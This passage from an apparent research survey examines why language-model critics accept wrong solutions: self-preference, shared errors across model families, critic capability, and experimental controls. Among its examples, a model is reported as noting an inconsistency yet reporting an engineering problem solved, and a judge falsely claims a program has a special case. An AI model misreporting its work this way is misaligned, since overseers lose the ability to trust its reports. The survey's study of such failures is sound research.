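Lu and colleagues ran a large version of this design on text problems. They used 21 post-trained models from four families (Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek), ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The nine datasets covered mathematics, science, commonsense knowledge, general knowledge, logic puzzles, Sudoku and matrix multiplication. The prompt always presented the solution as a student's answer.

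The researchers compared how critics judged their own solutions, those of other models in their family, and those of models from other families. Critics that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and their family, but slightly fewer from other families.

Their main measure is "verifier gain", the accuracy of the accepted solutions minus the generator's accuracy. If 20% of a generator's attempts are correct and filtering raises this to 31%, the gain is 11 points. Gains were smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when the critic came from a different family. But a generator that is right 95% of the time can't gain more than 5 points, whichever model checks its solutions, so a small gain is weak evidence of bias.

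Gains were also larger for mathematics and logic than for factual questions. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku against the rules without having solved it, but checking a fact usually requires knowing it. A critic that shares the generator's mistake should therefore be more likely to accept a wrong answer on factual questions.

Within a model family, larger critics rejected fewer correct solutions, but their false-acceptance rate was erratic and often rose, for instance when DeepSeek models judged each other. The rise is surprising because the largest model in a family judges only smaller models, whose errors should be easier to catch. If larger critics reject fewer solutions of both kinds, correct and wrong, that would suggest they apply a more lenient threshold. Results for models checking their own solutions are harder to interpret, because a larger critic is also judging a larger generator's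 errors.

Lu and colleagues measured similarity among the three smallest models from each family by converting their solutions into vectors that represent the text. Two models counted as similar if their vectors for the same problems pointed in similar directions. The more similar the generator and critic were, the more wrong solutions the critic accepted, both within families (24 pairs) and across them (108 pairs). A second measure, based on the probability the critic assigned to the generator's text, gave the same result.

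However, the researchers measured similarity without manipulating it. Two strong models may write similar solutions because both are usually right, and strong generators' errors tend to be harder for any critic to catch. The vectors may also reflect wording and layout, so a critic that accepts solutions more readily when their style is familiar could produce the same correlation as one that makes the same mistakes as the generator. An experimenter could manipulate similarity by training one copy of a generator to imitate the critic's solutions and another to imitate an unrelated model's. If the copies end up equally accurate, the experimenter can compare how often the critic accepts their wrong solutions to the same questions.

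The family labels are also imprecise. The "DeepSeek" models in this experiment are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its R1 model, so some pairs counted as cross-family consist of two Qwen-based models. This probably makes the difference between families look smaller than it is.

Researchers have also looked for family favouritism in quality scores. *Play Favorites* (2025) used human scores to adjust for quality and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own responses and those of their model families, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. Controlling for length barely changed the estimates. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) never has judges score their own output, which helps separate family preference from self-preference. It also records the probability each judge assigns to each response, to see how much of any family preference is a preference for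 predictable text.

### A critic's own errors on medical images

Jin and colleagues estimated the own-error effect directly, using six open vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and five datasets of questions about medical images. The 71% false-acceptance rate mentioned earlier comes from these models checking their own answers. False acceptance was more common than false rejection in 27 of the 30 model-dataset pairs.

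In the matrix experiment, all six models judged every wrong answer from all six, with the generator's identity hidden. This produced 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 wrong answers. A logistic regression estimated the own-error effect while controlling for each critic's general permissiveness and how hard each generator's wrong answers were to catch. The table gives this effect as an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of acceptance rise when a wrong answer is the critic's own. The last two columns come from a smaller test with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, and show how many percentage points more often the critic accepted its own answers than other models'.

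| Critic | Odds ratio for own errors | Own wrong answers | Own correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | +13.0 | +14.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | +36.0 | +10.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | +18.1 | +8.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | +14.0 | +13.1 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | +5.8 | +12.9 |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | +18.7 | +4.8 |

A critic that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would accept 78% of its own at an odds ratio of 2.32, and 93% at a ratio of 8.53. The ranking of the critics is less certain than the overall effect. Lingshu has the lowest odds ratio but the second-largest excess in the smaller test, which included only 100 wrong answers per generator.

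In the smaller test, critics accepted their own wrong answers an average of 17.6 points more often than other models' wrong answers. For correct answers, the difference was 10.5 points. Jin and colleagues conclude that critics' general preference for their own output can't fully explain the effect on wrong answers. But more than half of the 7.1-point gap between the two effects comes from one model, Gemma.

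A critic can also accept its own correct answers more often than other models' correct answers without recognising or favouring its own work. If it checks by solving the problem itself, it accepts its own answers, right or wrong, and accepts other models' answers only when they match its own. This would produce higher acceptance of both its correct and its wrong answers.

### Hiding the proposed answer

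If critics accept wrong solutions because they defer to the proposed answer, hiding that answer should help. Jin and colleagues tested this by taking questions the models had got wrong and asking them again in a fresh session, without the earlier answer. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. A stricter count, which first set aside correct new answers, gave 75.7%. Only 8.3% of the new answers were correct, and the rest were wrong in another way or unclear.

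This favours shared error over deference, since most of the mistakes recurred even when there was no answer to defer to. The researchers also tried checking the original answer by comparing it with the new one. False acceptance was 83% to 95% across the five datasets, compared with 68% to 76% when critics saw the original answer and judged it normally. Critics therefore rejected the answer more often when they saw it, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were deferring to it.

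However, the result covers only the models' own errors, which a consistent model would be expected to repeat. Critics might still defer to other models' wrong answers on questions the critics can solve themselves. Even in this experiment, 125 of the 1,503 new answers were correct. It would be useful to know how often the critics had accepted the wrong answer in those cases, because shared error could not easily explain those acceptances.

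Seeing the proposed answer also seems to have influenced the critics somewhat. When they described the relevant parts of the image before seeing the answer, false acceptance fell to between 56% and 62%. But balanced accuracy rose by less than four points on every dataset, so most of that fall came from critics rejecting more answers, both correct and wrong.

A more specific question worked better. When a model's new answer differed from the original, the researchers had it write a question about the visual detail that would decide between them. A fresh session answered that question from the image without seeing either answer, and another session used its response to choose between the two. False acceptance fell to between 32% and 45%, and balanced accuracy improved on four of the five datasets. So the models were able to detect some of the errors they had accepted.

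### The selection problem

A critic may accept its own wrong solutions more often than another model's because it finds the questions harder. Its own wrong solutions all come from questions it got wrong, while some of the other model's come from questions the critic can solve easily.

Suppose a critic accepts 70% of wrong solutions to questions it can't solve and 10% of wrong solutions to questions it can solve, whoever wrote them. It accepts 70% of its own wrong solutions, because they are all to questions it can't solve. If it can solve 60% of the questions that another model got wrong, it accepts only 34% of that model's wrong solutions (0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 10%). The critic accepts its own wrong solutions about twice as often, even though it has no bias towards them. The matrix doesn't remove this problem, because difficulty depends on both the critic and the question, so row and column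 averages can't correct for it.

Checking work while solving may make the problem worse. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. When Qwen3 critiques a solution it checked while solving, it has already missed any remaining mistake once, whereas another critic is seeing that mistake for the first time.

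The regression by Jin and colleagues addresses part of the problem by letting each critic's permissiveness vary by question, and most questions had wrong answers from several models. But this kind of adjustment assumes that a question's difficulty for a critic is unrelated to whether the critic wrote the answer. The two are closely related here because a critic's own wrong answers exist only for questions it failed.

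#### Using the critic's unaided answer

One control is to have each critic answer every question on its own, in a separate session, before it judges any solutions. Suppose three critics are to judge the answer $96 to the shirt problem. On their own, one answers $100, another answers $96, and the third takes another 20% off the sale price and answers $64.

| Unaided answer | What accepting $96 would suggest |
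|---|---|
| $100 | Deference, or a surface cue |
| $96 | Shared error |
| $64 | Inability |

Neither the critic that answers $96 nor the one that answers $64 can solve the problem. If they accept the wrong solution equally often, their inability to solve the problem is enough to explain why. If the $96 critic accepts it much more often, sharing the solution's mistake matters. A critic's unaided answers vary between attempts, so the experimenter should collect several and use the proportion that give each answer.

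The experimenter can then compare a critic's own wrong solutions with those of other models only on questions the critic usually fails. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that judges were especially likely to favour their own wrong answers on questions where they performed poorly as generators. The selection problem could produce this pattern even if the judges had no preference for their own answers.

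#### Using a different wrong answer to the same question

The other control keeps the question fixed and changes the wrong solution, as Roytburg and colleagues did with pairs of answers. To test false acceptance, the experimenter would show the critic three wrong solutions to the same question, one at a time: its own, another model's with the same wrong answer, and another model's with a different wrong answer.

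If the critic accepts all three equally often, inability is enough to explain the result. If it accepts the two with its own answer more often than the third, it probably shares the mistake. As in the tests of style, different acceptance rates for the two solutions with the same answer would suggest that the writing or the details of the reasoning affect the critic's judgment.

The critic's wrong answer might be more plausible than the alternative. To rule this out, the experimenter can find one critic that usually answers $96 and another that usually answers $64, and have both judge both solutions. The results form a two-by-two matrix for a single question, and the odds calculation again removes the effects of each critic's permissiveness and each answer's plausibility.

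Strong models give few wrong answers to use in such a test. Roytburg and colleagues found a 20-point self-preference in Qwen2.5-72B from only 20 questions, though they had 37,448 pairs to compare across all their experiments. They also found that judges' votes were about equally uncertain whether the wrong answer was the judge's own or another model's, which fits their view that hard questions cause most of the apparent self-preference.

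### Frontier models on olympiad problems

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested self-checking on much harder material. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 recent, mostly open-ended olympiad problems. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions and found 780 steps wrong. The three models then judged the steps in their own and each other's solutions.

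Gemini and GPT-5 were both worst at catching errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors seem to be harder to spot in general. All three critics found Claude's errors the easiest to catch. As a critic, Claude marked nearly every solution correct, whichever model wrote it. Much of the variation in this small matrix can therefore be explained by how hard each generator's errors are to spot and how readily each critic accepts solutions, although Gemini might also have particular trouble catching its own errors.

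Judgements of correct steps showed more sign of favouritism. Gemini accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. As with the medical images, its own reasoning may just be easier for it to follow.

The false-acceptance rates are harder to interpret because the marking scheme counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, even if the step itself was valid. A critic that misses one early error may then accept many later steps that follow from it, so a generator's errors would seem especially hard to catch if it makes them early.

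*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) gives some evidence that critics also miss errors they rarely make themselves. Reasoning errors accounted for 26 of GPT-5.5's 94 failed proofs, but 74 of the roughly 112 invalid proofs it accepted as a critic. If critics missed only the kinds of mistake they make, these proportions should be closer. However, the invalid proofs it reviewed may have contained many more reasoning errors than its own, and errors of the same broad type can differ greatly.

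### Do different families make different mistakes?

If the shared-error account is right, a critic from another family should help only if it makes different mistakes from the generator. Models from different families do differ in their mistakes, but less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, using three datasets, the largest covering 349 models. Models agreed more on their errors if they had the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, though they made fewer.

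Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, connected this agreement to critics' verdicts. They asked 39 models 8,707 difficult questions, once as multiple choice and once in free text. Nine judges then decided whether each free-text answer was correct, without an answer key. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each judge was to each model:

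similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The adjustment matters because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on about 81% of questions even if their errors are independent. The measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, so it comes closer to measuring shared error than a comparison of text vectors does.

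All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to them, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's correct, although those models scored only 41% and 51% on multiple choice. If those scores also hold for free text, the judge accepted at least half of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers and at least 32% of Llama-3.1-70B's.

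These are minimum rates, so they don't prove that the judge was more lenient towards its sibling. The scores also combine correct and wrong answers. If a judge and a model get the same facts right, the judge will accept more of the model's correct answers, which raises the score without any false acceptance. The text-only evidence is therefore consistent with the medical-image results on the direction of the effect, but gives a less direct estimate of its size.

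#### Critics that fail together

Critics from different developers can also make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges to choose the better of two responses and measured how strongly their errors correlated. Among frontier models, the correlation was 0.42 between judges from different providers and 0.40 between three Gemini models, so changing provider made almost no difference. Between frontier models and small open models, it was only 0.07.

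The effect of such correlations on a panel of n judges can be expressed as an equivalent number of independent judges, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors:

equivalent number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar loss, with nine judges providing as much evidence as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same item.

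Faulty labels could cause some of the correlation among frontier models. The three judges were right on 91% to 93% of items in the main dataset, so even a few mislabelled items would make up a large share of their apparent errors, and judges that answered those items correctly would all be marked wrong together. Hossain and colleagues showed that random label errors barely changed the correlation among small open models, but those models make many more mistakes, so label errors matter less for them.

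Among the small models, judges from the same family had less correlated errors than judges from different families on one dataset, but more correlated errors on another.

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), judges seem to fail more independently. When Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 checked whether work met a list of requirements, their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. But errors with this little overlap can still be correlated. If two judges are each wrong on 10% of items and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, both are wrong on about 16% of the items that either gets wrong, compared with about 5% if their errors were independent.

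#### Is an unrelated critic better than a larger sibling?

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how much probability a second model assigned to the words of each answer, without asking it for a verdict. On multiple-choice questions, this measure separated right answers from wrong ones with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.73, against 0.59 for the generator's own uncertainty. So a second model's probabilities often contain information about errors that the generator's confidence doesn't reveal.

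That second model could come from the same family. For answers by a Llama model with one billion parameters, a larger Llama gave an area of 0.82 on the multiple-choice questions and an unrelated Qwen model gave 0.79. On trivia questions without supporting text, the larger Llama gave 0.94 and Qwen 0.74, though the larger Llama also answered more of the questions correctly. On school mathematics both gave 0.65, even though Qwen solved 90% of the problems and the larger Llama only 61%.

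An experimenter who wants a critic with different blind spots should therefore measure how often it makes the same mistakes as the generator, rather than just choosing one from a different developer.

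## Varying the capability of the critic

If critics accept wrong solutions mainly because they cannot find the errors, a more capable critic should accept fewer wrong solutions, and most of those it still accepts should be for problems it cannot solve unaided. Lu and colleagues' results cast some doubt on the first prediction, because false acceptance often rose with model size within a family. But size is only one way to make a critic more capable, and every way also changes something besides capability.

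### Four ways to make a critic more capable

The most common method is to compare a small model with a larger one from the same family. The larger model may also have been trained differently or be more lenient, and accuracy doesn't rise evenly with size. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on four sets of judging tasks. On LLMBar, a set of answer pairs designed to mislead judges, accuracy rose from 46% to 62% between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then only to 68% at 32 billion. On another set, the largest model did no better than the smallest. Moving to a developer's next release changes even more at once, and it helped less in this study, where none of the steps between successive MiniMax releases made a significant difference.

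A second method is to let the same model reason for longer. This is a cleaner comparison because the weights stay the same. However, extra reasoning gives the critic room to solve the problem itself instead of just reading the solution, so it may check differently as well as more. Some "thinking" modes also use their own prompts and sampling settings, which the experimenter should hold fixed where possible.

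The experimenter can also give the critic a reference answer. *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) did this with models that had to choose the better of two responses. All the models then reached about 95% accuracy, despite large differences in how well they solved the problems alone. But a critic with the reference answer only has to compare final answers, so it can do well without understanding the solution.

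A rubric, or list of criteria, tells the critic where to look without giving away the answer, and may also make the critic stricter. But it doesn't remove blind spots that models share. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language-model judges repeated 55.8% of a specialised judging model's errors on medical conversations, against a baseline of 27.5%.

The fourth method is to give the critic tools. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives a judge web search to fill gaps in its knowledge, and lets it abstain when it is too uncertain. An experimenter should test those two changes separately, because a critic that abstains on doubtful cases will accept fewer wrong solutions without finding any more errors. A search may also find the published answer, and so act as another kind of answer key.

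### The unaided-solving test

The critic's unaided answers, which help to identify shared errors, can also show whether it was capable of rejecting the wrong solutions it accepted. As before, the critic solves each problem several times before judging a wrong solution and its correct twin. It must judge them in new sessions, because a critic that has just written "$100" could reject $96 just by comparing the two numbers.

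Suppose a critic does this for 300 problems, with these invented results:

| Critic's own answers | Problems | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually right | 200 | 30 (15%) | 10 (5%) | 2.68 |
| Usually wrong | 100 | 60 (60%) | 30 (30%) | 0.27 |

Of the 90 false acceptances, 60 are on problems the critic can't solve. It accepts wrong solutions to those problems four times as often as on problems it can solve, and can barely tell them from correct ones, as the inability account predicts. The other 30 need a different explanation, or at least a narrower kind of inability, because the critic could produce the right answer but accepted a wrong one.

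Another critic might also accept 90 wrong solutions, but with 60 on the 200 problems it can solve and 30 on the 100 it can't. It would then accept 30% in both groups, so being able to solve the problem would have made no difference to its acceptance rate.

The comparison should use rates of false acceptance, not just counts. A strong critic given one wrong solution to each of 400 problems might be able to solve 380 of the problems itself, and might accept 10% of the wrong solutions to those and 70% of the wrong solutions to the other 20. It would make 38 false acceptances on problems it can solve and only 14 on problems it can't, even though it is seven times as likely to accept a wrong solution when it can't solve the problem.

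Lucky guesses can place problems the critic can't solve in the solved group. A critic that can solve 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest will get about 70 right, so one in seven of its correct answers is a guess. Repeated attempts help identify these guesses, and the experimenter can group problems with mixed results separately.

#### When a critic that can't solve the problem rejects it anyway

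A critic that wrongly calculates $64 for the shirt will reject both the wrong answer, $96, and the correct answer, $100, because neither matches its own. Its inability to solve the problem causes a false rejection instead of a false acceptance, so the test needs to include correct twins of the wrong solutions.

*Variation in Verification* found signs of this on hard reasoning questions, where critics' balanced accuracy fell below chance. A critic that always picks a wrong answer to a three-option question, and accepts only solutions that agree with it, rejects every correct solution. Wrong solutions have an even chance of matching the critic's answer, so it accepts half of them and its balanced accuracy is 25%. With open-ended answers, such matches are rare unless the critic and generator tend to make the same mistake. The inability account therefore predicts a concentration of false acceptances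 on unsolved problems only if the critic inspects the reasoning or its wrong answers often match the generator's.

#### Wrong verdicts on problems the model can solve

Sun, Yu and colleagues ran a test similar to the unaided-solving test. They had models solve problems and, separately, choose between two responses to the same problems. The models chose the wrong response on 14.9% to 35.2% of the problems they had solved, while random guessing would be wrong on 50%. Like the earlier tests with pairs of answers, this doesn't measure false acceptance directly.

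The rate also varied with the subject. For Qwen2.5-7B it was 33.7% on MATH and 44.5% on GPQA, which is close to the 50% that tossing a coin would give. GPQA is normally multiple-choice, so some of those problems may have been solved by guessing.

The researchers think models are worse at solving problems when their task is to judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to write its own solution before giving a verdict, and rewarded it for getting both right. This narrowed the gap more than twice as much as rewarding correct verdicts alone.

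It would therefore help to record a third answer, the one the critic reaches while judging. If it gets $100 alone but $96 after reading the wrong solution, the solution probably caused the error, as the deference account predicts. If it gets $100 both times and still accepts $96, it either failed to compare the answers or dismissed the difference. If it never works out a price while judging, it may not have used its ability to solve the problem.

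### Changing the critic and the generator separately

*Variation in Verification* tested 15 models as both generators and critics on problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model attempted every problem 64 times, which gave a good measure of what it could solve unaided.

The drop described earlier, in which Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's mathematical errors but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's, came from differences in the solutions. The critic was the same, and the researchers compared the generators only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. Weaker generators' solutions more often contained contradictions or basic arithmetic mistakes, or lacked a final answer. Strong generators' solutions tended to contain one early mistake and then follow consistently from it, as in the $96 solution.

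Faulty answer keys may account for some of the drop, since a strong generator's "errors" are more likely to be right answers that the key marks as wrong. An experimenter can check for this by having a person review a sample of the "errors" that critics accepted.

The size of the drop shows why the experimenter has to vary critic and generator separately. Suppose a company uses one model both to write solutions and to check them, then replaces it with a better one. The new model may be a better critic on any fixed set of solutions, yet accept a larger share of its own wrong solutions than the old model did, because its errors are harder to catch. To measure the critic's improvement, the experimenter has to give both models the same solutions to judge. Repeating this with solutions from weak and strong generators shows whether the improvement holds for subtle errors.

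Wrong solutions are harder to collect from strong generators because they make so few errors on easy problems. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, three large models chose the right answer in 96.9% of 1,170 school-mathematics cases by majority vote over four attempts. Only 24 cases had a mistake that choosing a different attempt could fix, so the researchers didn't test critics on those models' solutions.

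#### Does solving better mean checking better?

In *Variation in Verification*, models that solved more problems were also better critics on average, but the relationship depended on how hard the problems were. Difficulty was measured by how often the 15 models solved each problem.

On medium problems, critics' balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with their solving ability, but on hard mathematics problems it levelled off. In one group of hard problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of about 70% as critics. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, yet their balanced accuracy differed by about 10 points, so being able to solve a problem did not make them equally good at judging solutions to it.

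The inability account also doesn't easily explain why most critics were no better at catching errors on easier problems, even though they accepted more of the correct solutions. Only the two Qwen3 models tested with long reasoning caught more errors as problems got easier, and they too caught fewer when the generator was stronger. This is weaker evidence than the unaided-solving test would provide, because a problem that is easy for most models may still be hard for a particular critic.

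A stronger critic can accept more wrong solutions than a weaker one. When judging the strongest generator's answers to reasoning questions, GPT-4o caught a smaller share of the errors than Qwen2.5-7B, and both caught fewer than half. GPT-4o had slightly better balanced accuracy only because it also accepted more of the correct solutions. Accepting more of both looks more like a lenient threshold than an inability to solve the problems.

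### Right answers reached by bad reasoning

A critic that solves the shirt problem and gets $100 can reject the $96 solution without reading its reasoning. To find out whether it reads the reasoning at all, an experimenter needs a solution that gets $100 by mistake:

| Solution | Reasoning | Answer | A critic that only matches answers | A critic that checks the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "$80 is 80% of the original price, and 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100." | Sound | $100 | Accepts | Accepts |
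| "20% off means $20 off, and 80 + 20 = 100." | Faulty | $100 | Accepts | Rejects |
| "20% of 80 is 16, and 80 + 16 = 96." | Faulty | $96 | Rejects | Rejects |

The middle row distinguishes the two kinds of critic. The prompt has to make clear that the reasoning counts, because otherwise a critic could reasonably accept a solution for its right answer alone.

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built 1,001 items of this kind from school and competition mathematics. They deleted a necessary step, shuffled the steps, replaced the reasoning with a circular argument, or removed from the problem a fact that the solution relied on, but kept the final answer the same. They instructed nine models to grade the reasoning and gave them examples of how to mark such flaws. Any grade below full marks counted as catching the flaw.

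All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and caught at least 97.4% of the solutions with wrong answers. But they also gave full marks to many solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning. OpenAI's o1 gave full marks to 74.8% of these, GPT-5 to 48.4% and DeepSeek-R1 to 46.3%. The more recent models did better. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave full marks to 21.1% and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, to 16.6%.

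So the difficulty of the problems doesn't explain why these critics missed the flaws. But some of the flaws are debatable. A teacher might well give full marks to a solution that leaves out an obvious line. All the models did poorly when a step was missing, and so did the 195 people who took a version of the test with easier problems. Overall, the people caught 74.5% of the flawed solutions, only about six points below their success rate at solving problems.

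Style also made a small difference. Gemini 3 Flash had written the wrong-answer solutions, so critics might have recognised its style. When the researchers made Gemini imitate the original solutions, the share of errors that Claude Opus 4.7 missed rose from 2.6% to 11.3%. One would expect a much higher share if the flaws in right-answer solutions were no harder to notice.

#### Swapping the answer inside the model

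To test whether the right answer itself caused the acceptances, Sun, Yeo and colleagues took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and raised each final answer by one, leaving the reasoning the same. A solution ending in $100 would then end in $101. In a second test, called patching, they left the text alone and changed the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. They recorded the activations at the wrong answer, then inserted them at the same place while the model read the right answer. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed.

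| Critic | Answer changed in the text | Activations patched in every layer | Activations patched in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

More than half the verdicts changed in every model when the researchers patched every layer, so the answer had a large effect on whether these critics accepted the solution. It is less clear that the right answer stopped them from detecting the original flaw. Raising the answer by one also creates a new error, because "80 + 20 = 100" no longer leads to the stated price of $101. A critic might reject the solution for that error and still miss the bad reasoning. To rule this out, the experimenter could change the later steps to fit the new answer and check which error the critic names.

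The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict from GPT-oss-20B's activations whether a solution's reasoning was sound. It was right about 89% of the time on solutions the model had graded correctly, but less than half the time on flawed solutions the model had accepted. It might have learned to predict the model's verdict instead, because the reasoning in its training examples was sound whenever the model had accepted it. But a second classifier, trained with wrongly accepted solutions included, did little better than chance on them. This suggests that the activations often didn't represent the flaw, at least not in a form that a simple classifier can find.

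#### Bigger critics and missing steps

In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) also deleted necessary steps from solutions and asked four judges whether the answer followed. The judges accepted 78% to 99% of these solutions. Gemma-4-26B, the largest judge, accepted 95%, while the much smaller Gemma-4-E2B accepted 78%.

The larger Gemma model rejected 29% of solutions containing an invented fact, but only 5% of those with a missing step and 2% of intact ones. Its d′ was about 1.5 for invented facts and 0.4 for missing steps, while the smaller model's was about 1.0 for both. The larger critic therefore looks better on invented facts and worse on missing steps. Madiraju notes that a judge could reasonably accept a solution whose missing step is easy to infer. Madiraju also notes that the largest model ran at reduced numerical precision and on different software, so size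 wasn't the only difference.

### What critics do when they accept a wrong solution

Critics' written reasoning suggests that a capable solver can miss a simple flaw because it repairs the solution and then grades the repaired version. In one example from Sun, Yeo and colleagues, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike ride, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end. The solution leaves out the step that subtracts the 15 miles. DeepSeek-R1 noticed the gap, decided that the student had done the subtraction "internally", and gave full marks. In another case, GPT-6 Astra gave a circular argument full marks after crediting the student with an equation that wasn't there.

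Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked at false acceptances in a different setting, where a weaker model judges a stronger one. The stronger model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its answer. In some runs, another strong model reviews the answer and argues for or against it. (The paper calls this reviewer the "critic", but the judge is the critic in the sense used in earlier sections.)

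Some of the problems came from ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one. In 89% to 100% of the false acceptances on these puzzles, the judge adopted the proposer's rule and checked the answer against it without working out its own. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 accepted the claim that the answer was made of copies and reflections of the input, then confirmed that the cells the proposer had pointed to fitted this pattern. One of the puzzle's examples contradicts the rule, but the judge never tested the rule on that example. The answer was wrong in 165 cells.

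On programming problems, the two weaker judges mostly repeated the proposer's claims as if they had checked them. A single model labelled the judges' reasoning and no human checked its labels, so the percentages are approximate.

The proposer's argument had a large effect on the verdicts. Converting the paper's figures for Opus 4.5 into error rates gives the following, based on 47 wrong answers and 72 correct ones:

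| What the judge saw | Wrong accepted | Correct rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 40% | 35% | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| The answer and the proposer's argument | 70% | 4% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| The answer and arguments from both models | 47% | 1% | 2.3 | 1.1 |

The proposer's argument helped the judge recognise correct answers, but also made it accept far more wrong ones. Adding the reviewer reduced false acceptance without making the judge reject more correct answers, but it made no measurable difference in the two pairings where the reviewer was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

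A critic might adopt someone else's rule out of deference or because it has no rule of its own. Opus 4.5 could solve only 29% of the puzzles unaided. The unaided-solving test would help distinguish these explanations. If the judge adopted the proposer's wrong rule even on puzzles it could solve, that would be much better evidence of deference than how often it did so overall.

Letting the judge run code could separate the explanations on programming problems. In one case, a program given zero printed 4 instead of 1, and the reviewer pointed out that it failed on this input. The judge, GPT-oss-20B, wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for zero and accepted it with 99% confidence. If the judge could run the program and still accepted it after seeing the 4, an inability to trace code would no longer explain the verdict.

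#### Sorting the misses

*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) gave models engineering problems, some of which contained a contradiction, and sorted each failure to reject a flawed problem as "noted", "misjudged" or "unexamined". The same categories would work for false acceptances. In one problem, a gauge reading conflicts with the calculated position of a beam. GPT-6 Astra replied that it couldn't solve the problem. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote that the reading was inconsistent but still reported the problem as solved (noted). Claude Sonnet 5 discussed the reading but concluded that it was consistent (misjudged), and Claude Haiku 4.5 used it without question (unexamined).

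If a critic notes the error and accepts the solution anyway, that would suggest a lenient threshold. If it misjudges the error or never examines it, inability is a better explanation, although a critic might also skip a step because it assumes the author is right. These categories can be hard to apply. In a transcript from *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, a critic wrote down that a runner had covered 380 metres in 60 seconds, a detail that made the solution wrong, and then marked the condition as satisfied. It is hard to tell whether the critic noticed the conflict.

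Rejections also need sorting, because a more capable critic might catch more errors or might just object more often. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 the planted error and a judge's explanation, and has it check whether the explanation identifies that error. Vague objections and explanations that point to a different mistake don't count. If a larger critic rejects more wrong solutions but identifies the planted error no more often, it has probably become stricter rather than better at finding errors.

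### Why stronger critics look less biased

More capable critics also tend to be less sensitive to surface cues, as in the length test by Zhou and colleagues. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern on LLMBar, where swapping the order of the two answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts but only 12% to 15% of the MiniMax models'. Their measure of bias towards padded answers was 0.55 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for MiniMax.

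Across the eight judges, the more accurate ones tended to change a smaller share of their verdicts when the order changed (correlation −0.957). Yang and colleagues warn against concluding that greater capability causes the bias to shrink. The correlation comes from one dataset and only two model families, which differ in much more than accuracy.

Part of the correlation between accuracy and resistance to reordering is also arithmetic. A judge that changes its verdict when the answers swap places must be wrong in one of the two orders. If it does this on 32% of pairs, its accuracy averaged over both orders can't exceed 84%.

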